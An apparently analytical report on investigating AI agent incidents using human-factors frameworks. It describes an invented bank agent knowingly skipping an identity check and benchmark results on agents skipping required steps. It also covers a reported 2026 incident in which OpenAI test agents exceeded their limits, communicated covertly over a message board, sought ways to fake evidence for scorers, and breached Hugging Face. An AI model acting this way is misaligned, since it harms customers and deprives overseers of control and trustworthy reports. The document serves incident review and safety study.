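Some safety specialists would object to the last finding altogether. HPOG (2021), a human-performance group in the oil and gas industry, points out that people depart from procedures that are irrelevant, too numerous or contradictory. It considers labels such as "procedural violation" counterproductive and recommends studying the gap between the written procedure and the actual work. The five questions address most of this objection because four of them are about the instruction and the working conditions. Reviewers still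 need a way to record that an agent had a clear, workable rule and set it aside, or they will keep rewriting rules that were already clear.

### An address changed without an identity check

Suppose a bank's customer-service agent can update account records. Its system prompt tells it to change a contact detail only after it has sent a code to the phone number on file and the customer has entered that code. If the customer can't enter the code, the agent should pass the case to a member of staff.

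One evening, someone pretending to be the account holder writes that she has moved house, and that she has just come out of hospital and left her phone there. She gives the correct date of birth. The agent changes the address without a code, and the bank later posts a replacement card to it.

The reviewers first check the scaffold's log, which shows that the agent's input contained the full system prompt when it saved the change. A postal address is a contact detail, so the rule applied. They find two instructions that weighed against following it. The customer asked the agent to skip the code, but a user's request ranks below the system prompt. A policy file told the agent to complete address changes in one conversation "where possible", which allows for cases that need a member of staff. The code service and the transfer tool were both working.

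The reasoning trace answers the fifth question. The agent wrote that the rule required a code, that the customer could not receive one, and that it would go ahead because her date of birth matched and she seemed distressed. So the agent knowingly broke the rule, in the limited sense that it wrote down the rule and its reason for not following it.

The same wrong address could have had other explanations.

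| What the reviewers might have found | Finding | Would repeating the rule help? |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold had shortened the conversation and cut the rule | Missing | Yes, if the repeated rule reaches the input |
| The agent wrote that "contact details" meant only phone and email | Misread | Only if the new wording names postal addresses |
| A second line in the system prompt said to accept a date of birth as proof of identity | Conflicting | No, the bank has to remove or rank one of them |
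| The code service was down and the agent had no way to reach staff | Unworkable | No |
| The agent wrote down the rule and a reason for skipping it | Knowingly broken | Probably not much |

The reviewers can test the last row. They rerun the conversation 1,000 times without changes, and the agent skips the check in 90 runs. They then repeat the rule immediately before the agent acts, and it skips the check in 84 of another 1,000 runs. The difference is 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. Repeating the rule may have done nothing, and at best it prevented about a third of the failures. If the agent had overlooked the rule, the reviewers would expect a much larger fall, perhaps to fewer than ten.

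The reviewers also rerun the conversation without the mention of the hospital but with the missing phone, and the agent skips the check in 22 of 1,000 runs. The appeal to sympathy accounts for most of the failures, which they could not have learned by asking only whether the agent knew the rule.

### Routine and exceptional violations by a model

If the agent knowingly broke the rule, reviewers should next ask whether the violation was routine or exceptional. Shappell and Wiegmann distinguish the two by whether the act is typical of the operator and tolerated by those in authority, regardless of how shocking it was.

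For a model, reviewers can replace "typical" with a rate. In the bank's case, they would sample ordinary address changes and count how often the agent skips the code. A high rate suggests a routine violation, and reviewers should then look for who or what allowed it. It might be a manager who saw the omissions in weekly reports and let them pass. It might be an automated grader that checked only whether the new address was correct, in which case training could have rewarded the agent for skipping the code.

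Shappell and Wiegmann write that exceptional violations by people are especially hard to predict, and that those who commit them often cannot explain them. Reviewers also cannot predict which conversation will trigger a model's next exceptional violation, but they can estimate how many to expect. If an agent skips one check in 1,000 and handles 10,000 address changes a month, it would skip about ten checks a month. The bank may have to accept those as routine or prevent them, even though each looks like an isolated case.

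### How often agents skip required steps

Researchers have begun to measure how well agents follow procedures, and the results depend heavily on whether the test checks the steps the agent took. The best-known tests, τ-bench (2024) and its successor τ²-bench (2025), give an agent tools and a written policy and have it talk with a simulated customer. They mainly check whether the records end up in the right state and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. The τ-bench paper acknowledges that an agent can reach the right state while breaking the policy, for instance by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

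*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to measure that blind spot. Its 120 tasks cover banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In one, a customer reports an unauthorised payment. If the bank wants written confirmation of a report made by phone, US rules require it to say so during the call and to give an address for the letter. Two agents could file identical disputes even if only one told the customer about the letter.

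Each run receives one score for the outcome and another for the process. For the process score, a program checks matters such as the order of steps and the use of permitted tools, and a language model judges the wording, for instance whether the agent made a misleading promise. The run passes on process only if it passes both checks.

Yu and colleagues tested seven models and kept 840 runs, one for each model and task.

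| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome, process followed | 116 | 13.8% |
| Right outcome, process not followed | 466 | 55.5% |
| Wrong outcome | 258 | 30.7% |

A test that checked only the outcome would have passed 582 runs, and 80% of those broke at least one process requirement. Every model produced such runs. The ranking of the models also changed when process was counted, so a company that chose its model by outcome scores might not get the one that follows procedures best.

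The 13.8% figure comes from a strict test in which one failed item, however minor, fails the whole run, so a poorly timed notice counts as much as a missing authorisation. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed the translation of regulations into test items, and Yu and colleagues say that a failure in the test does not establish a breach of the law. The scores also don't show why an agent skipped a step. To find out, a reviewer would need to answer the five questions for each of the 466 transcripts.

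CXBench also can't measure how consistent a model is, because it has only one run for each model and task. τ-bench measures consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* attempts. If an agent has probability *p* of following a rule on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of following the rule every time is *p*ᵏ. The bank's agent followed the rule in 91% of the unchanged reruns, so its chance of doing so eight times in a row is 0.91⁸, or about 47%.

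*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces MAC-Bench, which checks an agent's whole sequence of actions against rules drawn from regulations while applying four kinds of pressure: authority, urgency, empathy and obfuscation. Agents that kept succeeding at their tasks under pressure often became much less compliant. The hospital story in the bank's case is an appeal to empathy, so a bank that tested its agent only with calm customers would probably underestimate the risk.

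Other benchmarks start from standard operating procedures, the step-by-step instructions that companies write for routine work. *SOP-Bench* (2025) uses complex industrial procedures. According to Yu and colleagues, it does not explicitly score whether the agent followed the procedure, while two similar benchmarks, SOPBench and SOP-Maze, do. Building such tests takes a lot of work because someone has to turn informal instructions into conditions that software can check. *MANTRA* (2026) automates much of this work and uses formal logic to find and repair inconsistencies before it accepts a test. Its suite has 285 tests in six domains, and the checks are detailed enough to help developers diagnose how an agent failed. Writers of real procedures could use similar logic checks to find conflicting instructions before an agent encounters them.

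### When the agent already knew the rule

The July 2026 attack is the most important real case of agents recognising a limit and going past it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks, and that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

A reviewer asking the five questions would find that the limit was in the agents' input and that it applied. Other agents urged them to break it, but a message from another agent arrives through a tool and should rank below the developer's instructions. The traces show that the agents knew they were breaking the limit, and many could not have completed their task within it, so the reviewer could record both findings.

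Restating the limit would have been a poor remedy, because agents that wrote that the attack was out of scope already knew about it. Agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, and many responded by researching ways to fake the evidence. A stronger warning that threatened stricter checks could have encouraged more of this, though nobody has tested that on the July agents.

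Written instructions can still affect behaviour. OpenAI measured a large fall in attacks with its product scaffold and system prompt, and the prompt may have caused part of that fall, so reviewers should test a new instruction in reruns before dismissing it. Rule-following can also weaken over a long session, and repeating an instruction may help more in that case.

Where repetition fails, a developer can take the choice away from the agent. In CXBench's default mode, the agent can only prepare a draft, and the software submits it after the customer confirms the details. This guarantees that the customer confirms, but the agent can still omit a required notice. The bank could make its address tool reject any change without a completed code. That would have stopped all 90 failures in the unchanged reruns, provided the agent had no other way to edit the record.

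## Drift within a session, across training and among the people in charge

Drift is when behaviour or practice gradually moves away from what was specified. A bank that finds its AI agent skipping identity checks will want to know whether the agent has drifted or has always skipped them. Safety researchers have studied drift in people and organisations for decades, and attribute it mostly to what people learn from experience. A model in use may learn nothing from one day to the next, so a reviewer who writes "the agent drifted" has to find out what changed.

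### How people and organisations drift

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured work as a space with three edges, beyond which the company fails financially, the workload becomes unacceptable or the work becomes unsafe. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) argues that people constantly try small variations in how they do a job. They learn which take less effort, and managers tell them which cost less. Both pressures push the work towards the safety edge.

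Extra layers of defence can hide this movement, because someone who breaches one layer sees no effect while the others hold. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for cargo, passengers, timetables and sailing were each trying to save money or time in their own area, and none could see the combined effect.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a similar process at NASA and called it the normalisation of deviance. Her 1996 book made the phrase popular, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. For years engineers found erosion on the O-rings, the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, but the shuttle kept coming back. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the warnings looked harmless at the time. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the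 engineers had fixed the problem. Some damage was so unusual that nobody expected to see it again, and some was so common that it seemed normal. The commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger wrote that NASA took growing risks apparently "because they got away with it the last time". Engineers came to accept falling foam in much the same way before Columbia broke up in 2003.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer, examined how American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994. He attributed the shootdown to practical drift, which his book's publisher, Princeton University Press, describes as the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

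Sidney Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* applies his term "drift into failure" to Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after a screw mechanism in its tail wore out. The manufacturer had recommended greasing the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. Without breaking any rules, the airline extended the interval to 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991, 1,600 in 1994 and about 2,550 in 1996. Each extension started from the previous interval, immediately saved time and money, and seemed safe because that interval had caused no trouble.

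Dekker concludes that incident reports can miss drift when the rules change along with the practice. Before 1985, the airline could have treated a missed wear check at 2,500 hours as an incident. By 1996 its approved schedule allowed about 9,550 hours between checks, so going past 2,500 hours without one was no longer an incident to report. To catch this kind of drift, a reviewer should compare practice with the original rule as well as the current one.

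### What the theories assume about the operator

In all four theories, someone departs from a standard, sees no harm and treats the departure as the new starting point. This requires memory of earlier attempts, feedback on how they turned out, and behaviour that changes in response.

A model with fixed weights and no stored memory cannot drift in this way from one session to the next. Its ten-thousandth session begins with the same weights and system prompt as its first. The invented refund agent, for example, could not have drifted from session to session over its weekend of wrong payments. If its error rate had risen between Saturday and Sunday by more than chance would explain, the reviewers should have looked for a change in the customers, the tools or the other inputs.

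Four processes can still produce a change that looks like drift. They leave different evidence, and reviewers can test for each one.

| Process | What changes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Change within a long session | The text in the model's input | Put the same decision early and late in a session |
| Reinforcement during training | The model's weights | Run saved copies from different points in training on the same tasks |
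| A new version, prompt or stored memory | The weights, instructions or notes that a session starts with | Restore the old items one at a time |
| Relaxation by supervisors | People's habits and the limits they set | Plant requests that people should refuse, and count the approvals |

### Change within a long session

During a session a model has a kind of memory, because its input includes what it has already done. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether this leads agents away from their goals. They had models manage a simulated investment portfolio, with a system prompt to either maximise profits or minimise carbon emissions. The agents then received news stories and emails from unhappy stakeholders that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch to it.

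To measure drift, Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline run without this pressure. If an agent put 80% of its available money into suitable shares in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its score was 0.2. Incident reviewers also need a baseline, because breaking a rule once doesn't show that an agent has drifted if it never followed the rule perfectly.

All four models, which date from 2024, drifted to some extent. When the system prompt simply gave profit as the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding a few sentences that told the agent to pursue only profit and ignore emissions reduced the drift significantly.

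In a harder version of the experiment, agents had to pursue a temporary goal first and then return to the main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases across 240 runs, although it sometimes kept a few shares that it should have sold. The other models also tended to drift more by failing to sell shares than by buying the wrong ones. A reviewer who searches a log only for wrong actions could therefore miss much of the drift.

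Arike and colleagues then tested whether the agents drifted because more text had accumulated after their instructions. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. In another test, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense. Drift increased with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations in this second test were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

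Newer models did better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave it to models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They scored drift at each step as 0.5 − 0.5(A − M)/T, where A is the money in suitable shares, M the money in unsuitable ones and T the total. The score is 0 when all the money is in suitable shares and 1 when it is all in unsuitable ones. Over 30 steps under pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed at or very near 0.

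The results were different when the newer models took over a session in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually identified the correct goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder test with a long temporary phase. Several of the other models invested new money correctly but left the old holdings unchanged.

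When a company moves a long task to a better model halfway through, the new model may continue the first model's mistakes. Reviewers should record which model wrote each part of a transcript, since the model that took the harmful action may have been continuing a pattern that another model started.

A model that respects the instruction hierarchy may still drift. When the system prompt directly conflicted with a user's message, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it drifted readily after a handover. Menon and colleagues found that some of their results carried over to a simulated emergency department, but the effect of a handover depended heavily on the setting. They used only 10 runs per experiment in the trading simulation and five in the hospital one, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The rates may not hold for current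 agents, but the handover test is easy to repeat on them.

Drift within a session may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that models moved away from a user's instructions during long conversations but settled at a finite distance, and that reminders of the goal reduced it. It describes drift as a process with some randomness in which new deviations and a pull back towards the goal come into balance. A simplified version without the randomness is

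dₜ₊₁ = a·dₜ + b

where dₜ is the distance from the goal at turn t, a is the share of it that carries over, and b is what each turn adds. If a is below 1, the distance settles at b/(1 − a). With a at 0.8 and b at 0.05, that is 0.25, and a reminder that halved b would halve the final distance too. Under this pattern, shortening a session from 500 turns to 300 would achieve very little, because the agent would have reached its plateau long before.

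### Why long runs fail more often without drift

A long run gives an agent more chances to break a rule even if the agent itself doesn't change, as with the July agents and their message board. If the chance is a constant 0.1% at each step, independent of earlier steps, the agent's chance of breaking the rule at least once in n steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 1% for 10 steps, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. A reviewer who saw only those three figures could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent becomes less careful during a run.

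The evidence for drift is a rising rate *per step*. In the table, two invented agents each complete 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps. One has a constant rate of 0.1%, while the other's rate rises steadily from 0.02% to 0.18%.

| | Constant rate | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one violation | 632 of 1,000 | 632 of 1,000 |
| First violation in steps 1–100 | 95 of 1,000 runs (10%) | 28 of 1,000 runs (3%) |
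| First violation in steps 901–1,000 | 39 of 406 runs still clean (10%) | 69 of 437 runs still clean (16%) |

The overall totals are identical, so they cannot show which agent drifted. The raw counts of first violations are also misleading. The constant agent's count falls from 95 to 39 because fewer clean runs remain, not because the agent improved. Reviewers have to divide each count by the number of runs still clean at the start of that stretch.

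Even a rising rate per step can have causes other than drift. An agent may get the chance to delete a database only near the end of its work, so all its dangerous actions would come late. Long runs may also involve harder tasks, as many did in July 2026, when agents persisted with tasks they could not solve. Reviewers can address the first problem by measuring violations per opportunity to break the rule instead of per step, and the second by comparing early and late steps of the same task.

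The best check for drift within a session is an experiment. The bank's reviewers could make the same request to skip an identity check at the start of some sessions and after 200 routine messages in others. If the agent gives in 90 times out of 1,000 at the start and 180 times out of 1,000 after the messages, something about the longer session has changed its behaviour. The reviewers then replace the messages with unrelated text of the same length. The content of the messages is responsible if the count falls back to about 90. If it stays near 180, the cause is the length of the session, and the bank could start new sessions sooner or summarise old messages.

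### Behaviour that training reinforces

Models do learn from uncaught shortcuts during reinforcement learning, because training strengthens any shortcut that earns a reward. The reward has much the same effect as a safe landing had at NASA, except that it changes the model directly, without any engineer having to be persuaded that the shortcut is acceptable.

OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site. The site gave it no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that it could obtain administrator powers, used them to change the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model in the Hugging Face attack. Overall cheating also rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

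During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. A developer that tracked only the overall rate would have missed this increase. OpenAI now plans to base its thresholds for intervening in a training run on how severe the behaviour is, which could catch a change like this if the developer classifies severity correctly.

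OpenAI believes the agents began communicating as a side effect of legitimate training. It trains models to work together through an approved collaboration tool, and some apparently kept trying to collaborate on tasks where the tool was switched off. Agents left notes in shared storage, often as reminders to themselves, and other agents found the notes and inferred that other agents were present.

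This history may also help explain why agents set up a new message board so soon after OpenAI rebuilt the package service in July. OpenAI had trained the agents while the old board was open, and rebuilding the service removed the messages but did not change the model's weights. The agents used a different method the second time, but OpenAI thinks the earlier reinforcement probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to them.

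The training trends are limited evidence. The chart for probing covers only part of one run. After the attack, OpenAI measured the behaviour by searching reasoning traces for signs it had by then learned to recognise. The measured rate could rise if the model began to write about its probing more openly, or if more of the later tasks were broken. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot keep every training task working.

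To rule out these explanations, a developer can test copies of the model saved at intervals during training on the same tasks under the same conditions, including some tasks with missing tools. If the rate of probing rises from copy to copy, the model has changed. The developer should check the actions as well as the traces, so that a copy that writes more in its traces isn't mistaken for one that probes more. Comparing copies doesn't identify which rewards were responsible. That would take a search of the training records and ideally an ablation test.

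A tendency that grows during training remains when training ends, so reviewers of an incident may find a steady failure rate in use and a rise only in the training records.

### New versions, prompts and memories

Behaviour can also change between sessions because a company has changed the model or system prompt. This shift is usually sudden, as with the system prompt that set Grok talking about South Africa. Reviewers can compare the date of the shift with the change log.

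A gradual release can make the jump between versions look like drift. Suppose a new version skips a check in 6% of cases, the old one skips it in 1%, and the company moves another tenth of its traffic to the new version each day. The combined rate is 3.5% on the fifth day and 6% on the tenth. The system seems to get steadily worse over ten days, although neither version changed. Plotting the rate separately for each version would show two flat lines.

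The effects of two changes made together are harder to separate. If the bank had replaced both the model and the prompt in June, its reviewers would need to rerun all four combinations. They might find that the agent skips the check in 1% of runs with the old model and old prompt, 1% with only the model replaced, 2% with only the prompt replaced, and 6% with both. Restoring either the old model or the old prompt would then prevent most of the skipped checks, and a review that blamed only one change would be incomplete.

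Small differences in a prompt can greatly affect how well an agent keeps to its goal. Menon and colleagues compared two system prompts that differed in whether they explicitly told the agent to use its whole budget, including shares it already held. After a handover, GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently with the explicit prompt but struggled with the other. The apparent drift was probably due in part to an ambiguous instruction.

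An agent can also fail to change when its instructions do. Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, whereas the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. A company that corrects a faulty prompt after an incident should therefore restart sessions already under way, or at least test whether they follow the new prompt.

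The theories of human drift fit agents with stored memory best. Suppose the retailer had let its refund agent save notes for later sessions, and the agent wrote that refunds on "returned" orders went through without trouble. Later sessions would read the note, check less carefully and perhaps add more notes. Each copy of the agent would still forget everything, but the notes would accumulate, and the agent's practice could drift from the written rule much as Snook described.

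The July message board worked in a similar way for a whole group of agents. Agents recorded techniques that had succeeded, and others could learn techniques they had never tried. Reviewers can test the influence of such a store by rerunning a task with its contents from several earlier dates, and once with the store empty.

### Supervisors who relax

Theories of how people drift apply without adjustment to the people who oversee an agent, because they remember earlier work, have other things to do, and find that most of what they approve turns out fine.

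Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and that, over time, they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue.

A study that Anthropic published in February 2026 measured how users' habits change with experience. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises as they use it more. It is more than 40% for people who have completed at least 750 sessions, according to an unofficial summary on the site jc-aiwiki. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, according to the same summary, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45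 seconds.

This looks like the start of the pattern Vaughan described, with each harmless session making the next approval easier. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for beginners, according to jc-aiwiki. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them stepping in when something seems unusual. They may have moved from approving every step to watching the work and intervening, which could be a better use of their attention.

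*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reproduced by The Greek Courier, describes the shift as a steady accumulation of trust. It adds that part of the shift may come from users changing the default settings to give the agent more independence as they become familiar with what it can do. People who dislike handing over control may also stop using the product before their 750th session, which would create a selection effect. Following the same users over time would show how much individuals change.

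To tell whether people are letting more bad actions through, a company needs to know the share of *bad* requests they approve, which none of these figures measures. Even the 93% is ambiguous, because a careful supervisor would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. The company can measure this share by planting dummy requests that clearly break a rule and that its software will never carry out. If supervisors refuse 180 of 200 such requests in their first month and 120 of 200 in their sixth, the share they approve has risen from 10% to 40%.

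Reviewers should also compare changes in limits with the starting point. The retailer's support manager raised the refund limit from $20 to $100. A reviewer should ask whether $20 was the original limit or the result of earlier increases, and what evidence supported each increase. Months without a loss would be weak evidence if the fraud check had been catching the errors.

Relaxed supervision can also make a model appear to drift. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action in a constant 0.1% of requests. If supervisors catch 90% of these attempts, 0.01% of requests end in harm. If they catch only 60%, 0.04% do. A reviewer who looked only at this fourfold rise in incidents would blame the agent, even though its behavior has not changed.

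## Supervision and organisation around the model

HFACS has two levels for the people around an operator: unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Both apply to AI systems almost unchanged, because managers still set the schedule, choose the safeguards and decide who monitors the system. Reviewers may overlook both levels if they stop at "the model did it", just as accident investigators once closed many cases with "human error".

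### The Tempe crash of 2018

In March 2018 a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system and employed a safety driver to sit at the wheel and take over when it failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers the software, the driver and the company.

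The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 45 miles per hour. It tracked her until the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It reclassified her several times as different objects, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). By the time it calculated that a collision was imminent, it could not brake hard enough to prevent one. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency solely to reduce the severity of a crash it could no longer avoid, and relied on the driver to do so. The company had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

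The driver was looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. At 45 miles per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 30 metres before braking, and a car braking firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 29 more to stop. These distances are based on typical values, not measurements from Tempe, but they fit the NTSB's finding that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or to hit her less hard.

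The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It ruled out fatigue, intoxication and inexperience, and called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine that nearly always works. It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

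These findings fit HFACS easily. Weak oversight of drivers is inadequate supervision, the one-person crew is a planned inappropriate operation, and the missing safety plan belongs under operational process. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's oversight of road testing, but HFACS has no heading for this because its categories stop at the organisation. Reviewers of AI incidents face the same limit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs a research nonprofit, complains in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that OpenAI can run thousands of agents with no oversight, requirements or licensing. He overlooks the reporting laws, but these apply after an incident and do not require anyone to approve a test beforehand.

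After the crash, Uber made Volvo's safety systems available again and revised its own software. Replacing only the driver would have left the next one alone in the same car with the same safeguards switched off. Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Later NTSB investigations have examined the machine and its maker more closely. In 2020 the board reported on a Tesla that had steered itself out of its lane and into a barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone. The probable cause included both the car's steering and the driver's inattention, and the board listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers as a contributing factor. In January 2026 the board opened an investigation into Waymo, whose driverless taxis had passed stopped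 school buses in Austin, Texas. Those cars had no driver, so the investigators have to look for causes in the software, the company and its remote staff.

### The missed chances at OpenAI

OpenAI had several opportunities to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, trace these opportunities back to late May, but some staff had raised concerns earlier. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The two employees say OpenAI added no security measures. A spokesperson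 said the company takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package service. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access it should not have had. OpenAI describes no response. This may have been the most valuable chance to intervene, because closing the board in May might have kept training from reinforcing the habit. OpenAI does not say how much of the model's training came after 26 May.

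On 27 June a security tool flagged an agent scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator-level access to the service the day before, and they kept it for another eight days.

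The outage late on 4 July finally led OpenAI to take the service offline and rebuild it. Responders removed the shared login credentials from new runs and reported the vulnerability to the software's maker. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about it, so they treated a group of cooperating agents as a faulty service.

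Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Six minutes after midnight on 8 July, by the clock in OpenAI's records, agents were on the internet again.

The table gives the HFACS category that best fits each missed chance, and the evidence that could change it.

| Missed chance | Category | What could change the label |
|---|---|---|
| Executives put speed ahead of the employees' warning | Operational process, which includes time pressure | The full emails, and whether the monitoring the employees wanted would have covered these runs |
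| Nobody is known to have acted on the late-May observation | Failure to correct a known problem | If the team had nobody to tell, operational process fits better |
| On-call staff advised against stopping the run on 27 June | Failure to correct a known problem | If no rule said when to stop a test, operational process fits better |
| Leaders handling the outage did not know about the board | Organisational climate, which includes the company's structure | Whether anyone had sent them the findings of 27 June |
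| OpenAI restarted the evaluations on 7 July | Planned inappropriate operations | Who approved the restart and what they knew |

All of these labels could also apply to a human operator. If OpenAI had hired human hackers for the test, and they had left each other notes and taken over a shared server, a reviewer could use the same table.

Supervisors of agents have less time to act. OpenAI reports that in under 13 hours, its agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrative access across several. A supervisor who puts off a decision until the next working day may be too late, so a reviewer should compare how long each decision took with how fast the agents were acting.

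### The review OpenAI left for later

OpenAI limits its August report to technical lessons. It acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents in training and testing. As of late November 2026, it does not appear to have published the results.

The report describes new escalation rules, but a reader cannot judge whether they address the problem without knowing why the old arrangements failed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the report contains essentially none of the reasoning of OpenAI employees. A reviewer of the 27 June decision would want to know what information the on-call staff had, how many similar alerts they had seen, who had the authority to stop a run, and whether a release date depended on it. Agents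 in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so an alert about scanning may have looked routine.

Outsiders have had trouble getting this kind of information. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. It also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, a reviewer should look for causes common to these cases rather than treat the July incident as isolated, though the complaint's opening does not explain what counts as a loss of control. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

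### Just culture and the culpability test

Once a review identifies a decision like the advice of 27 June, someone will ask whether to discipline the person who made it. Safety specialists recommend a just culture, in which people can report honest errors without fear of punishment but remain accountable for recklessness. A just culture is stricter than the blameless postmortem, whose writers assume that everyone acted reasonably. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped spread the idea of just culture in American hospitals, proposed consoling people who make simple errors, coaching those who have slipped into risky habits, and disciplining those who knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk.

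In 1997 James Reason, who devised the Swiss cheese model, set out a culpability test for telling these cases apart. In outline, it asks five questions:

1. Did the person intend the harm as well as the act? If so, the act was sabotage or something close to it.
2. Was the person ill or under the influence of drugs or alcohol?
3. Did the person knowingly break a rule? If the rule was available, clear, correct and workable, the act may have been reckless. If it wasn't, the organisation helped to cause the violation.
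4. Would a colleague with similar training have done the same thing in the same circumstances? Reason called this the substitution test. If the answer is yes, blame is out of place. If it is no, the organisation should still check its selection and training before calling the act negligent.
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? Someone who does may need retraining even when this error was blameless.

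Nothing suggests that anyone intended harm with the advice of 27 June. The third question depends on whether OpenAI had a rule for stopping a test. California's complaint alleges that the company broke its own policies, but the complaint's opening does not link that allegation to this decision.

OpenAI could run the substitution test as an experiment by giving 20 responders from other teams the alert and the findings as they stood that day, without mentioning Hugging Face, and asking whether they would stop the run. If 17 would let it continue, the advice reflected how the company trains its staff, and disciplining one person would achieve little. If only three would, the individual's judgement would need more explanation. The responders must not know how the case ended, because people who know the outcome tend to find the warning signs obvious.

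Sidney Dekker has objected that people draw the line between honest error and recklessness rather than find it. In a company, the person who draws it is usually a manager with an interest in where it falls.

The dispute over three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 illustrates his point. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports the company's statement that Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had violated clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the decision was not about raising safety concerns and that it would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company told him orally, without giving details, that it dismissed him because of how he had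 communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni denies leaking the company's intellectual property.

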